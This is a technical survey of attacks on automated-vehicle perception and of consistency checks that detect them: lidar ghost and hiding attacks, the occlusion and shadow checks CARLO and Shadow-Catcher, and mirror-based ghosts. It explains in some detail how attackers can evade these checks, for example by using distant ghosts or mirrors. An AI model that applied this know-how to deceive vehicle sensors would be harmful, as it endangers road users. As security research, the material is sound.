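# Detecting attacks on vehicle perception by checking whether sensors agree

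## What does it mean for a vehicle's sensors to disagree?

Automated vehicles, and many cars with driver assistance, use several kinds of sensor at once to observe the road. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Software turns their output into a constantly updated list of the objects around the vehicle, which the vehicle uses to steer and brake. Since 2015, security researchers have shown that an attacker can corrupt this list without touching the vehicle, for example by firing a laser at the lidar or putting a printed pattern on a traffic sign.

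Most of these attacks deceive only one sensor, so they tend to produce a contradiction. For example, the lidar may return points in the shape of a car where the camera image shows bare asphalt, or a "car" may appear that moves in a way no real car can. A consistency check flags sensor data when two sources contradict each other or when one source contradicts a physical rule. However, sensors also contradict each other on ordinary drives, when there is no attack.

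### What each sensor measures

Researchers test many attacks and defences on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, recorded KITTI from a station wagon around Karlsruhe in autumn 2011, using four cameras and a 64-beam lidar. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, added radar. They drove two cars through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. Their dataset holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with 1.4 million 3D boxes marking the objects' true positions.

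Each pixel in a camera image records the brightness and colour of light arriving from one direction. A single image doesn't directly measure how far away an object is, so software has to estimate the distance from cues such as apparent size. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, attributes the poor 3D accuracy of camera-only detection to this estimate.

Lidar supplies the missing range by firing a laser pulse, timing the echo and computing the distance as $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the round-trip time. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 cm. Repeating the measurement over many horizontal and vertical angles produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one scan. The points are accurate to a few centimetres but thin out quickly with distance. An object in nuScenes can have 12,000 lidar points at 3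 m but at most about 100 at 80 m. KITTI's scanner spread 64 beams over 26.8 degrees, so at 50 m the rows of points are about 37 cm apart and about four rows fall on a car 1.5 m tall. Newer equipment reaches farther. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a dataset from a vehicle with seven lidars and usable returns beyond 250 m, where the older datasets have none.

Radar sends out a radio signal and measures range from the echo's delay and speed from its Doppler shift. The nuScenes radars reach 250 m and measure speed to within 0.1 km/h. They measure only radial speed, which is speed towards or away from the sensor, so a car crossing at a right angle registers almost none. Radar also works well in fog and rain. However, it locates objects from side to side far less precisely than lidar does, and it returns few points, at most about ten from an object 50 m away in nuScenes.

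Two sensors can disagree only about a quantity that both measure. Camera and lidar both measure direction, while lidar and radar both measure range and, roughly, direction. A single camera does not measure range, so it cannot be used to check the lidar's range measurement directly. The projection below shows the consequence.

### From detection to braking

To detect objects, a neural network takes an image or a point cloud and returns boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a confidence score. Fusion combines information from different sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on perception, distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw or lightly processed data before detection, from late fusion, which merges the finished boxes. In late fusion, the software projects the lidar's 3D box into the image and measures its overlap with each camera box, usually as intersection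 over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the overlap is above some threshold, the software treats the two boxes as one object.

Tracking links detections over time into tracks, the estimated paths of single objects. A tracker typically keeps an object that goes undetected for a frame or two and discards a box that appears only once. The planner predicts where the tracked objects will go and chooses a path and a speed, and the controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it, as Khan and colleagues point out, so one false box early on can cause hard braking.

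Fusion combines inputs that may conflict into one answer, and that answer no longer shows the conflict, so fusion is not itself a consistency check. If the design lets lidar dominate, a false object in the lidar data will appear in the fused output. Guesmi and Shafique state the underlying assumption that at least one sensor will be reliable in most conditions, but this does little to identify which one. There is also little evidence on how well fusion withstands attacks. In *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had evaluated only four of them against a system with sensor fusion.

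### Laying a lidar point over an image

To compare lidar with a camera, software has to work out which pixel each lidar point should fall on. Geiger and colleagues write the projection for KITTI as a chain of matrices, here without their indices:

$$\mathbf{y} = P\,R\,T\,\mathbf{x}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the point's position as the lidar measured it. $T$ is a rotation and a shift that re-express the position from the camera's standpoint, since the two devices sit in different places on the roof. $R$ is a small rotation that brings the images of several cameras into a common plane. $P$ holds the focal length and the image centre and turns the 3D position into a pixel. For a point $X$ metres to the right of the camera, $Y$ metres below it and $Z$ metres ahead, the last step comes down to

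$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_u, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_v$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(c_u, c_v)$ the image centre. Double $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ together and $u$ and $v$ do not change. Every point along a ray lands on the same pixel. A rectangle in the image therefore corresponds to a whole pyramid of space, its frustum, and a false lidar object anywhere inside the frustum of a real car falls on the real car's pixels, which is the gap that the frustum attack exploits.

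The matrices have to be accurate, and calibration is how they are measured. A nuScenes front camera has 1,600 pixels across 70 degrees, which gives a focal length of about 1,140 pixels. Suppose the lidar has rotated sideways by one degree relative to the camera. Every projected box then lands about 20 pixels off. A car 1.8 m wide at a distance of 20 m spans 103 pixels, and the shifted lidar box still overlaps the camera box with an intersection over union of about 0.68. At 80 m the same car spans 26 pixels and the overlap falls to 0.13, low enough that the boxes would count as two different objects under many matching rules. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* gives an accuracy of 0.1 degrees for its vehicle, which would keep the overlap at 80 m around 0.86. Geiger's team recalibrated every day to avoid drift, but a car in daily use is unlikely to be recalibrated that often.

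Timing matters as much as geometry. A lidar that turns 20 times a second takes 50 ms per turn, during which a car crossing at 50 km/h moves 70 cm. Both datasets deal with this by having the lidar trigger the cameras. In nuScenes, each camera exposes its image when the laser sweeps across the middle of its view. Even so, the cameras take 12 images a second and the lidar makes 20 scans, so some scans have no matching image. Software can correct the points for the vehicle's own movement, but the movement of other objects is known less accurately, so some misalignment on them remains.

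### What an attack leaves behind

An attack on perception can create a ghost object, which perception reports although nothing is there. It can also create a hidden object, a real one that perception fails to report, or make perception report a real object with the wrong position or label. A ghost can make the vehicle brake or swerve for nothing, a hidden object can lead to a collision, and a displaced object can make the tracker follow a path that the real object never took. Because trackers bridge short gaps, an attacker has to hide a pedestrian frame after frame, whereas a ghost may need only a few frames to cause hard braking.

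How much contradiction an attack leaves depends on the attacker's effort. Naive spoofing deceives one sensor and ignores what the other sensors or the scene show. Consistent deception makes the sensors appear to agree with each other, or makes a sensor appear to agree with the physical rule. Zhang and colleagues list, for instance, physical objects optimised so that camera and lidar both miss them. An adaptive attacker knows the check and designs the attack to pass it. A check that catches every naive attack in an experiment may catch few adaptive ones, so readers need to know which attacks were tested to interpret a detection rate.

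### A car on an empty road

Sensors disagree when, for example, the lidar detector reports a car 20 m ahead and the camera detector reports nothing there. Projected into the camera image, the lidar detector's box covers about 100 by 85 pixels, and a person looking at the image would also see empty road there.

A consistency check turns this into a number. One possible score is $s = 1 - m$, where $m$ is the largest overlap between the projected lidar box and any camera box. Here no camera box overlaps at all, so $s = 1$. The check raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Two probabilities then describe its quality:

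$$\text{detection rate} = P(s > \theta \mid \text{attack}), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = P(s > \theta \mid \text{no attack})$$

Lowering $\theta$ raises both rates. Only a score that separates the two situations more cleanly can improve one rate without worsening the other.

A false alarm rate also needs a unit. An annotated frame in nuScenes contains on average 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. If a check wrongly flags one object in a thousand, and the errors are independent, 2.7% of frames contain a false alarm. At 20 scans a second, that is about one every two seconds. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would be different, but a rate of 0.1% per object still means far more false alarms than 0.1% per hour. Tests on KITTI or nuScenes don't give the rate for an average hour of driving, because Geiger's team recorded KITTI only in daylight and Caesar's team hand-picked the nuScenes scenes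 for being interesting.

When the lidar detects a car on a road where the camera detects none, someone may be spoofing the lidar. But the attack could equally be on the camera. A projected image or a printed pattern can make a camera detector miss a real car, in which case the lidar is right and the vehicle should brake. A person who looked at the road and saw no car would have reason to doubt that a pattern was fooling only the detector, but the vehicle can't rely on a person to look. The check shows that the two sensors conflict, but it cannot by itself show which one is wrong.

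Sensors can disagree without an attack. One cause is a sensor fault, such as a camera that keeps delivering an old image. Another is a detector error. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, found that a common lidar detector trained on nuScenes still reported a car after they had thinned the car's lidar points to ten. A detector that sensitive will probably also mistake some stray reflections for a car. A camera network can miss a dark car at night even though the car is in the image. The last possible cause is misalignment, where both sensors report the same car but the software looks for it in the wrong part of the image.

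These benign disagreements leave different traces. A calibration error shifts every object in the image similarly, while a ghost affects only one. A missed detection leaves the car in the pixels, where rechecking the raw image may find it. A radar return at 20 m can also support the sensor that reports an object there. A check that uses such evidence can do better than one that only compares boxes, but it relies on more assumptions, which an attacker can study.

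### Lidar spoofing in 2026

How much this matters depends partly on whether lidar spoofing works outside the laboratory. For some years, almost all the evidence for spoofing came from one old sensor, the 2016 Velodyne VLP-16. Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, and the VLP-16 was the only one on which they could draw a point pattern of their choosing. They could place more than 6,000 false points in a frame, to within about 10 cm.

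Newer lidars counter spoofing with features originally added to prevent interference between lidars. One of these, timing randomisation, varies when each pulse leaves. To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker must time a pulse to within a few nanoseconds. If the attacker doesn't know when the lidar fired, the point lands anywhere from metres to more than a hundred metres off, depending on the lidar model. In one team's simulations with five detector designs, all trained on KITTI, ghost cars succeeded in 80 to 100% of cases without randomisation and in 16 to 34% on average with it. But the protection depended heavily on training data, and a detector trained on nuScenes still detected the ghost car every time, even with its points scattered. Another feature, pulse fingerprinting, sends pulses in pairs with a coded interval and rejects echoes without it. In the same simulations,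 it hardly affected ghost cars but cut the success of attacks that hide real objects by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16, an older lidar.

Hiding is the more robust attack, because it does not need precise timing. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses that drown out the true echoes, and the object's points scatter at random. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported tests of this attack on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They aimed from the roadside at a car approaching at 60 km/h from 110 m away. The attack hid a pedestrian from a lidar with randomised timing in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, roughly its braking distance. In stationary tests, an adaptive version removed 96 to 100% of the points in its target area from two lidars with pulse fingerprinting. On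 the road, it hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 m. The result at shorter range is hard to interpret, since the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. Using an older lidar, the team also made a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h and stop for a nonexistent wall at 15 km/h.

Papers from 2026 disagree about how worrying this is. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) says spoofing is hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact. The 2025 road tests show that purpose-built equipment can sustain it, at least on a straight, flat road and against a lidar whose height the attackers know. There is less dispute about ghosts. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which presents its own injection attack, acknowledges that the attack requires a known scan pattern and that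 randomised timing or pulse signatures may weaken it. But *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) concludes that neither feature is enough to stop an attack from hiding pedestrians. For a vehicle with a recent lidar, hidden objects are therefore a likelier threat than ghosts, and a check that looks only for ghosts misses them.

Lidar hardware that better resists false echoes is still in development. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, randomise both the interval between two pulses and the ratio of their strengths, and accept an echo only if both match. Under a flooding attack, their October 2026 prototype kept 73% of the points with the strength code and none without it. They ran the test indoors, applied the strength code to the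 recorded data afterwards, and tried only one kind of attack. An attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses back to it would require a different defence.

The flood is at least easy to notice, because it replaces the pedestrian's points in the point cloud with noise. Sato and colleagues expect a simple measure of randomness to detect this noise. Such a test can warn the vehicle that its lidar is blind in that direction, but it cannot recover the missing points.

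## Can occlusion and shadows in lidar data expose a fake object?

A laser pulse stops at the first solid surface it meets, so a real car leaves an empty region behind it in the point cloud, called the lidar shadow. A ghost car doesn't block pulses, so most of them pass through the place where it seems to stand and return from the road or buildings beyond. A vehicle can check for this contradiction using only its lidar data.

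The contradiction can be faint, because false points displace true ones. By default, a lidar records only the strongest echo of each pulse, so each successful false echo removes one true point from the scene behind it. An attacker who overwrote every pulse crossing the ghost would give it a perfect shadow. Occlusion checks rely on attackers having too few points for that, and the number they need falls steeply with distance. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted the points that KITTI's 64-beam lidar recorded at different distances:

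| Average number of points | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 45–50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,040 | 865 | 405 | 208 | 117 | 36 |
| Pedestrian | 455 | 207 | 99 | 62 | 42 | 16 |
| Empty road, 2 m by 2 m | 859 | 288 | 196 | 103 | 73 | 10 |

In 2020, the best spoofing equipment in the literature could inject about 200 points into a sector 10 degrees wide. A real car returns ten times as many points at 5 to 10 m, but about the same number at 20 to 25 m.

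### Counting the points behind a car

A detector may report a car 7 m away from only 200 points because it also has to recognise distant and half-hidden cars, which return few points. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that the lidar detectors of the time accepted such sparse patterns even directly in front of the vehicle, with nothing blocking the view. They copied the patterns of distant and half-hidden cars to a spot 5 to 8 m ahead, and the attack succeeded in about 80% of attempts on average.

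Their defence, CARLO, runs after the detector and examines each box in its output. The first of its two tests, laser penetration detection, takes the frustum that the box subtends as seen from the lidar and computes

$$r = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{frustum}}}$$

where $N_{\text{behind}}$ is the number of points in the frustum beyond the box and $N_{\text{frustum}}$ is the number of all points in the frustum.

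For example, the frustum of a box 7 m away might contain 2,000 points. If the car is real, perhaps 1,900 of them lie on its body. The other 100 come from pulses that passed through the windows or around the rounded corners, since the box is slightly larger than the car. The ratio is then $100/2{,}000 = 0.05$. If the car is a ghost made of 200 points, the other 1,800 come from whatever is behind it, and the ratio is 0.9. These counts are rounded for illustration but are in line with the KITTI averages.

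If the ratio is low, CARLO accepts the object as real. If the ratio is inconclusive, CARLO runs a slower test called free-space detection. It divides the box into small cells and marks a cell as free if a pulse crossed it on the way to a more distant point. A real car's box has few free cells, because the pulses stop at the car's near side and the space behind that side is unobserved. Most cells in the ghost's box are free, because the 1,800 pulses passed through them.

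CARLO cut the average attack success rate from about 80% to 5.5%, but it also discarded 0.5% of real vehicles. Sun and colleagues checked those by hand, found that none was close in front of the autonomous vehicle, and concluded that losing them would not have changed how it drove. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) later rebuilt CARLO from its description and confirmed that it stops most naive ghosts at close range.

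### Building occlusion into the detector

CARLO corrects the detector's output without changing the detector. The same 2020 paper also proposed sequential view fusion (SVF), which does change the detector. Many lidar detectors process the point cloud as seen from above, where an empty spot looks the same whether a pulse passed through it or no pulse ever went there. In the front view, the scene as it appears from the lidar, every pulse has its own position, and a sparse ghost appears as a few near points scattered among far ones. SVF first runs a network on the front view to give each point a confidence score. It then feeds the points and their scores into the main detector, which can learn during training to give less weight to points that look wrong from the front.

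SVF lowered the average attack success rate further, to about 2.3%. However, it requires developers to retrain the detector, and Sun and colleagues measured a slight drop in the detector's accuracy on ordinary scenes. Hau and colleagues argue that this drop could do more harm than the fake objects, since a detector that misses real objects endangers people even when there is no attack. CARLO works with any detector and needs no retraining, so it is easier to add to an existing vehicle.

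Detectors still report ghost cars, although they have improved a great deal since 2020. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated spoofing on recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset and tested nine detectors published between 2021 and 2026. Ghost cars of 100 to 1,000 points succeeded in 7 to 54% of cases, depending on the detector and the attack. These rates aren't comparable with the 80% from 2020, because *ATLAS* counted a success only when the detector's box closely matched the ghost's intended position and size. The detectors that did best on ordinary data tended to be the most vulnerable to ghosts.

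Zhang, Panse and colleagues blame a common training method. Developers copy the points of a car from one scene and paste them into another to give a detector more examples, often without removing the points that the car would have hidden. The training data then contains many cars with road visible behind them, all labelled as real. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When the team gave one detector a memory of which parts of the scene should be occupied, ghosts became more successful in five of six settings, which suggests that missing context is not the main problem. If the explanation is right, better detectors will not fix the problem unless their training data represents occlusion correctly, which SVF was meant to build in.

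### Why CARLO fails at 30 m

CARLO's good results come from tests on ghosts 5 to 8 m ahead. Hallyburton and colleagues kept the attack naive but moved the ghosts to 30 m, and found that it succeeded almost as often with CARLO as without it. With 200 injected points at that distance, CARLO separated real cars from ghosts about as well as random guessing.

A lidar sends its pulses at fixed angles, so they spread apart as they travel, and the number crossing a car-sized frustum falls with the square of the distance. A frustum at 27.5 m is 3.7 times as far away as one at 7.5 m, so the count should fall by a factor of about 13, from 2,040 to roughly 150. The KITTI average for 25 to 30 m is 117.

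At that range, an attacker who can fake 200 points can overwrite more pulses than there are. Suppose 120 pulses cross the frustum and the attacker replaces the echoes of 110. Only ten true points remain behind the ghost, so the ratio is $10/120 = 0.08$, barely above the 0.05 of the real car in the earlier example. Free-space detection also becomes less effective, because ten passing pulses can mark little of the box as free.

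An attacker can exploit this by starting the ghost far away and bringing it closer scan by scan. Hallyburton and colleagues show an attack in which CARLO fails to detect the ghost at 40, 30 and 20 m. By the time the ghost is close enough for CARLO to detect, the vehicle has been tracking a car that seems to be speeding towards it, and may already have braked or swerved.

### Turning CARLO against a real car

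Because CARLO discards objects that seem to let the laser through, an attacker can try to make a real car look transparent by injecting points behind it. If a false echo is stronger than the car's own, the lidar records the false one, and a point moves from the car to the space beyond it. Hallyburton and colleagues tried this with 200 points placed at random behind real cars in KITTI scenes. At 50 m, the attack made CARLO discard the car in more than 40% of cases.

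This attack also gets easier with distance. Suppose 40 pulses cross the frustum of a car 50 m away, with 38 points on the car and two behind it. If false echoes behind the car replace 20 of its points, 18 remain on the car and 22 lie behind it, which raises the ratio from 0.05 to 0.55. At 7 m, moving 200 of the car's 1,900 points raises the ratio only from 0.05 to 0.15.

A slow vehicle could recover from this, because the car would reappear as the vehicle approached. But at 100 km/h, a vehicle braking at 7 m/s² needs about 55 m to stop, so it could not stop before reaching a stationary car first detected at 50 m. CARLO therefore protects best against nearby ghosts, and it gives attackers a new way to hide distant cars that the detector had correctly found.

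### Looking at where the points lie

CARLO has a weakness at close range too, because it relies on a car being large and dense. Hau and colleagues placed 200 spoofed pedestrians 6 m ahead of the vehicle and found that their penetration ratios overlapped with those of real pedestrians between 0.5 and 0.8. A person fills only part of the surrounding box, so many pulses pass beside even a real pedestrian's body. Free-space detection didn't help. The team thinned 60 real pedestrians to 60 points each, and the results were mostly zero for both the thinned and the full versions. The detector they used accepted every thinned version as a pedestrian.

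Their own check, Shadow-Catcher, uses both the presence and the position of points behind an object. To find out whether shadows are common enough to rely on, the team marked them by hand in 120 KITTI scenes. Of 607 objects, 597 had a recognisable shadow. The rate was lowest for pedestrians, at 41 of 45, because the shadow of a person standing in front of a car can't be clearly distinguished from the car.

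For each detected object, Shadow-Catcher first predicts where the shadow should be. Seen from above, it draws lines from the lidar through the corners of the object's box, and the two outermost lines form the sides of the shadow. The length follows from similar triangles:

$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the lidar to the far edge of the object, $h$ the object's height and $H$ the height of the lidar. With a lidar 1.8 m above the road, a car 1.5 m tall whose far edge is 10 m away casts a shadow 50 m long. An object as tall as the lidar casts an endless shadow along the road, so the software needs a maximum shadow length.

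Shadow-Catcher examines only the lowest 20 cm above the road in this region, because a tree or a taller vehicle behind the object can return points from above the shadow. In a top-down view, those points would appear to be inside the shadow and cause false alarms. Of the heights the team tried, 20 cm gave the best results. On an empty road, this layer contains echoes from the road surface, but a real object should block the echoes behind it.

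Even a real shadow may contain a few stray points, often near its edges, where the predicted outline is least accurate. Shadow-Catcher gives these less weight. Let $a$ be a point's position along the shadow, from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end, and $b$ its position across the shadow, from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side. The point's weight is

$$w = 2^{-a/\alpha} \cdot 2^{-b/\alpha}$$

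where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The anomaly score rescales the average weight $\bar{w}$ of all points in the shadow so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{\bar{w} - w_{\min}^2}{1 - w_{\min}^2}, \qquad w_{\min} = 2^{-1/\alpha}$$

The team set the alarm threshold at 0.2. With an illustrative value of $\alpha = 0.5$, a single point directly behind the object on the centre line has a weight of 1 and gives a score of 1. One halfway along the shadow and halfway to its side has a weight of 0.25 and gives a score of exactly 0.2. Because the score is an average, one badly placed point in an otherwise empty shadow is enough to raise an alarm, and an attacker can easily supply one.

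### Telling a ghost from a real object under attack

To deal with that problem, a second stage runs when the score is too high. It groups neighbouring points in the shadow into clusters, then calculates the number of clusters and the average number of points in each. A ghost usually has a lot of road surface behind it, which forms many clusters, while a real object whose shadow contains a few injected points has few clusters or none. In the KITTI tests, 86% of real objects' shadows contained no clusters, compared with 4% of ghosts' shadows. A small classifier trained on the number of clusters and their average size distinguished ghosts from real objects with about 96% accuracy.

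Hau and colleagues tested the system on 600 scenes, each with one ghost car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 m ahead. They made the ghosts from the points of real objects, thinned them to the 200-point limit and removed the true points that the false ones would have displaced. Using the shadow score alone, the system caught 94% of the ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects, for an overall accuracy of 94%. These results are for boxes taken from KITTI's labels. An independent re-test found much weaker performance with boxes from actual detectors.

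The false alarm rate is high for a check that might discard the objects it flags. The 120 hand-marked scenes contained an average of five objects each. If errors were independent, a 6.9% rate per object would mean a false alarm in about 30% of scenes, although the second stage would correct some of them. Most false alarms occurred when points from a larger object appeared in the shadow of a smaller one in front. The team considers this fairly harmless because the check will still confirm the larger object. That is reasonable for two parked cars, but less so for a pedestrian a few metres in front of a van, since the vehicle might plan to stop for the van and not the pedestrian. The check mostly missed ghosts in places where the lidar had recorded no road surface, so no road points could show through them.

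Speed was less of a problem for the Shadow-Catcher prototype, which took 3 to 21 ms per object on an ordinary desktop processor. Real objects took the least time because they rarely reached the second stage. Checking a real car took 4.4 ms on average, and checking a ghost car took about 20 ms. Hau and colleagues put the average for CARLO at 100 ms, more than twice Shadow-Catcher's slowest time for a ghost car.

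The team also considered an attacker who knows the whole system and wants it to reject a real object. The attacker must put enough points into the object's shadow, in the right number of clusters, for the classifier to mistake it for a fake object's shadow. The attacker can divide a limited number of points into many small clusters or a few large ones. When the shadow started empty, no combination of up to 200 points changed the classifier's decision.

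The team calculated this result for the classifier and did not test it by injecting points into scenes. They assumed that the attacker could place each point exactly, which favors the attacker. But they also started from an empty shadow, and 14% of real objects had shadows that already contained clusters, so attacking those objects might take fewer points. Still, Shadow-Catcher was designed with this attack in mind, unlike CARLO.

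### How far the shadow rule reaches

Shadow-Catcher has the same geometric limitation that makes CARLO fail at 30 m. At 15 to 20 m, a 2 m by 2 m patch of road returns about 196 points, so an attacker who can spoof 200 points could erase nearly all of them and give the ghost a convincing shadow. Even at 10 to 15 m, a pedestrian has only about 207 points. Hau and colleagues therefore put the effective range at 10 m. They argued that this was enough to stop ghosts that appear suddenly in front of the vehicle, and added that "no defense would be viable" if attackers matched the lidar's density.

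On older lidars, attackers have since reached that density. Zhang, Panse and colleagues cite a laser spoofer that injected 4,200 points in 2023 and an electromagnetic interference attack that injected 16,000 in 2025. Because the number of pulses that hit a car falls with the square of the distance, increasing the number of injected points from 200 to 4,200 reduces the minimum distance at which an attacker can imitate a real car from a little over 20 m to about 5 m, provided the attacker can concentrate the points on one object.

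That removes almost all of the range in which CARLO and Shadow-Catcher worked. A lidar with more beams recovers some of it, but four times as many pulses only double the distance. Timing randomisation probably helps more, because an attacker who cannot control where the points land cannot build a well-formed ghost with a clean shadow. Occlusion checks also offer little protection against a frustum attack, in which the ghost is placed in line with a real car, so that some of the car's shadow appears to belong to the ghost.

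For a vehicle with a recent lidar, a shadow check is most useful against a weak or careless attacker at close range. It can also reveal when a detector has mistaken a few stray reflections for a car, which can happen without an attack.

### Finding a hidden object by its shadow

Hiding an object from the detector does not necessarily hide its shadow. For example, an attacker may mount a specially shaped object on a car's roof so that the detector no longer recognises the car, but the car still blocks the laser and casts a shadow. Other attacks shift some of an object's points a short way along the laser's path, which confuses the detector but leaves the road behind the object empty of points.

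CARLO and Shadow-Catcher cannot use this clue because both start from a box the detector has already reported. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) starts from the shadows instead. The software takes a strip 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the vehicle and divides a thin layer near the ground into cells 30 cm across. It groups neighbouring cells without points into shadows. It then traces the path from each shadow back to the lidar and collects the points along the way, since something there must have blocked the laser. If those points lie outside every box the detector reported, the software groups them and marks a possible hidden obstacle.

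The team ran the method on 7,480 KITTI scenes with 10,426 labelled objects in the strip, and it matched 98.4% of the objects to a shadow. Most of the objects it missed were near the edge of the strip, so their shadows fell outside it. The false positive rate was 11.9%, but the false positives were mainly real objects that KITTI does not label, such as road dividers and traffic light posts. It is useful for a vehicle to notice a post, but not to raise an alarm about a hidden object at every one.

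The method locates obstacles only roughly. Its boxes enclosed only some of each object's points, so their intersection over union with the true boxes averaged 0.33. The estimated distance to the nearest edge was off by 1.8 m on average. The method also cannot tell a car from a pedestrian. The prototype took 36.5 seconds per scene, which is too slow for a moving vehicle, though it could analyse a recording after an incident. Hau and colleagues suggest locating obstacles from shadows alone, which would skip one of the two slow grouping steps.

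The test also provides little evidence about resistance to attack. To simulate a hidden object, the researchers removed its label and left the point cloud unchanged. This fairly models an attack that fools only the detector, but simpler methods may also work against such an attack. Autoware, for example, can group nearby points into obstacles without looking at shadows, and a vehicle could compare those groups with the detector's output. The shadow method also has to find the object's points, and it uses the shadow mainly to decide where to look.

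An attacker who knows about the method could inject points into the shadow so that it no longer looks empty. The 2022 paper mentions this attack but leaves it for future work. An attacker could also create a false shadow with a reflective sheet, which can leave an empty patch in the point cloud even with no obstacle in front of it.

Newer hiding attacks cause a more basic problem because they also disturb the object's surroundings. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes attacks that disturb the whole frustum as more powerful than those that shift or add a few points. In simulations by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, based on measurements from real spoofing equipment, an attack removed every point in a sector 20 degrees wide. At 20 m, that sector is 7 m across. The gap would cover the car, its shadow and the road on both sides, leaving no outline of a car and no points from which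 to locate one.

The shadow method would find the gap but no obstacle in front of it, so as designed it would report nothing. A simpler rule would work better here, in which the vehicle treats a nearby stretch of road as unseen rather than empty if that stretch should return hundreds of points but suddenly returns none.

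## Do these checks still work when the false returns come from mirrors?

Most of the defences so far depend on the attacker adding foreign light, as a laser spoofer does. Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting work against foreign echoes, and occlusion checks assume that the attacker can add only a few. A mirror only redirects the lidar's own pulses, so every false point is a genuine echo from a real surface, recorded in the wrong place.

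### Where a mirror puts a ghost

The lidar places each point in the direction it sent the pulse, which is correct only if the light travelled in a straight line.

Suppose a mirror stands on a street corner, 6 m from the lidar and at 45 degrees to its beam. A pulse hits the mirror, turns through a right angle and strikes a parked car 4 m to the left. The echo returns by the same route. The light has covered 20 m in about 67 ns, so the lidar records a point 10 m away in the direction of the mirror, 4 m behind the glass. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, give the general rule. If $\mathbf{m}$ is a point on the mirror and $\mathbf{n}$ the unit vector at right angles to its surface, a point $\mathbf{q}$ on the real car appears at its mirror image

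$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{q} - 2\big((\mathbf{q}-\mathbf{m})\cdot\mathbf{n}\big)\,\mathbf{n}$$

With the lidar at $(0, 0)$, the mirror at $(0, 6)$, the car at $(-4, 6)$ and $\mathbf{n} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula gives $\mathbf{p} = (0, 10)$, as before.

Pulses that hit other parts of the mirror reflect onto other parts of the parked car, and the sensor records each point at its mirror image. The ghost is therefore as dense as a real car 10 m away, although only the part that fits in the mirror appears. It also has a convincing shadow, because pulses that would have reached the road behind the ghost hit the mirror first.

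Mirror ghosts can get past the occlusion checks. The same team computed the CARLO and Shadow-Catcher scores for 191 mirror ghosts recorded from a real vehicle. CARLO's test flagged none of them when the bounding box fitted the ghost tightly, and two when the box was the size of a whole car. Shadow-Catcher's test flagged 68% of the ghosts at one setting, but it also flagged every simulated car at similar distances, and no setting separated the two groups. The comparison is imperfect because the ghosts were recorded on a real vehicle while the cars were simulated.

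### Adding and hiding objects on a real road

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) produced the ghosts in tests on a closed campus site. They fixed about $60 worth of mirror tiles to a white board at the edge of a junction, then drove a car with a 128-beam roof lidar towards it at 8 km/h. The mirror reflected the side of the car, so a copy of it appeared on the car's route. Autoware's detector reported an unknown object with 0.18 m² of mirror, a car at 65% confidence with 0.36 m², and a car at 74% confidence with 0.60 m².

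The team then had Autoware drive the vehicle towards the largest mirror. The vehicle stopped for the ghost at all three mirror angles they tried, but the angle affected how suddenly it stopped. According to the project's web page, *Research Summary*, the ghost appeared less than 3 m away at 30 degrees, so the vehicle braked late and hard during the turn. At 60 degrees, the ghost appeared more than 5 m away, and the vehicle stopped before turning.

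The confidence scores make the ghost look more reliable than it was. When Bouferroum and colleagues reanalysed the recordings, the same type of detector labelled the ghost a car in only 13 of 216 scans. But Autoware brakes for any obstacle in its path, whatever the label. With the largest mirror, the ghost blocked the path in 41 of 85 scans, so a check that examines only the detector's boxes would miss much of the problem.

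Yahia and colleagues also used a mirror to hide a real object. With the car parked, they placed a 50 cm traffic cone 4 m ahead and stood the mirror in front of it. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at all four mirror angles, and Autoware marked the spot as free space. This happens because the reflection of a flat road in an upright mirror appears as a continuation of that road. Flooding the lidar leaves noise or a gap where the road should be, but a mirror puts plausible road points there, so a rule that treats missing returns as a warning doesn't help.

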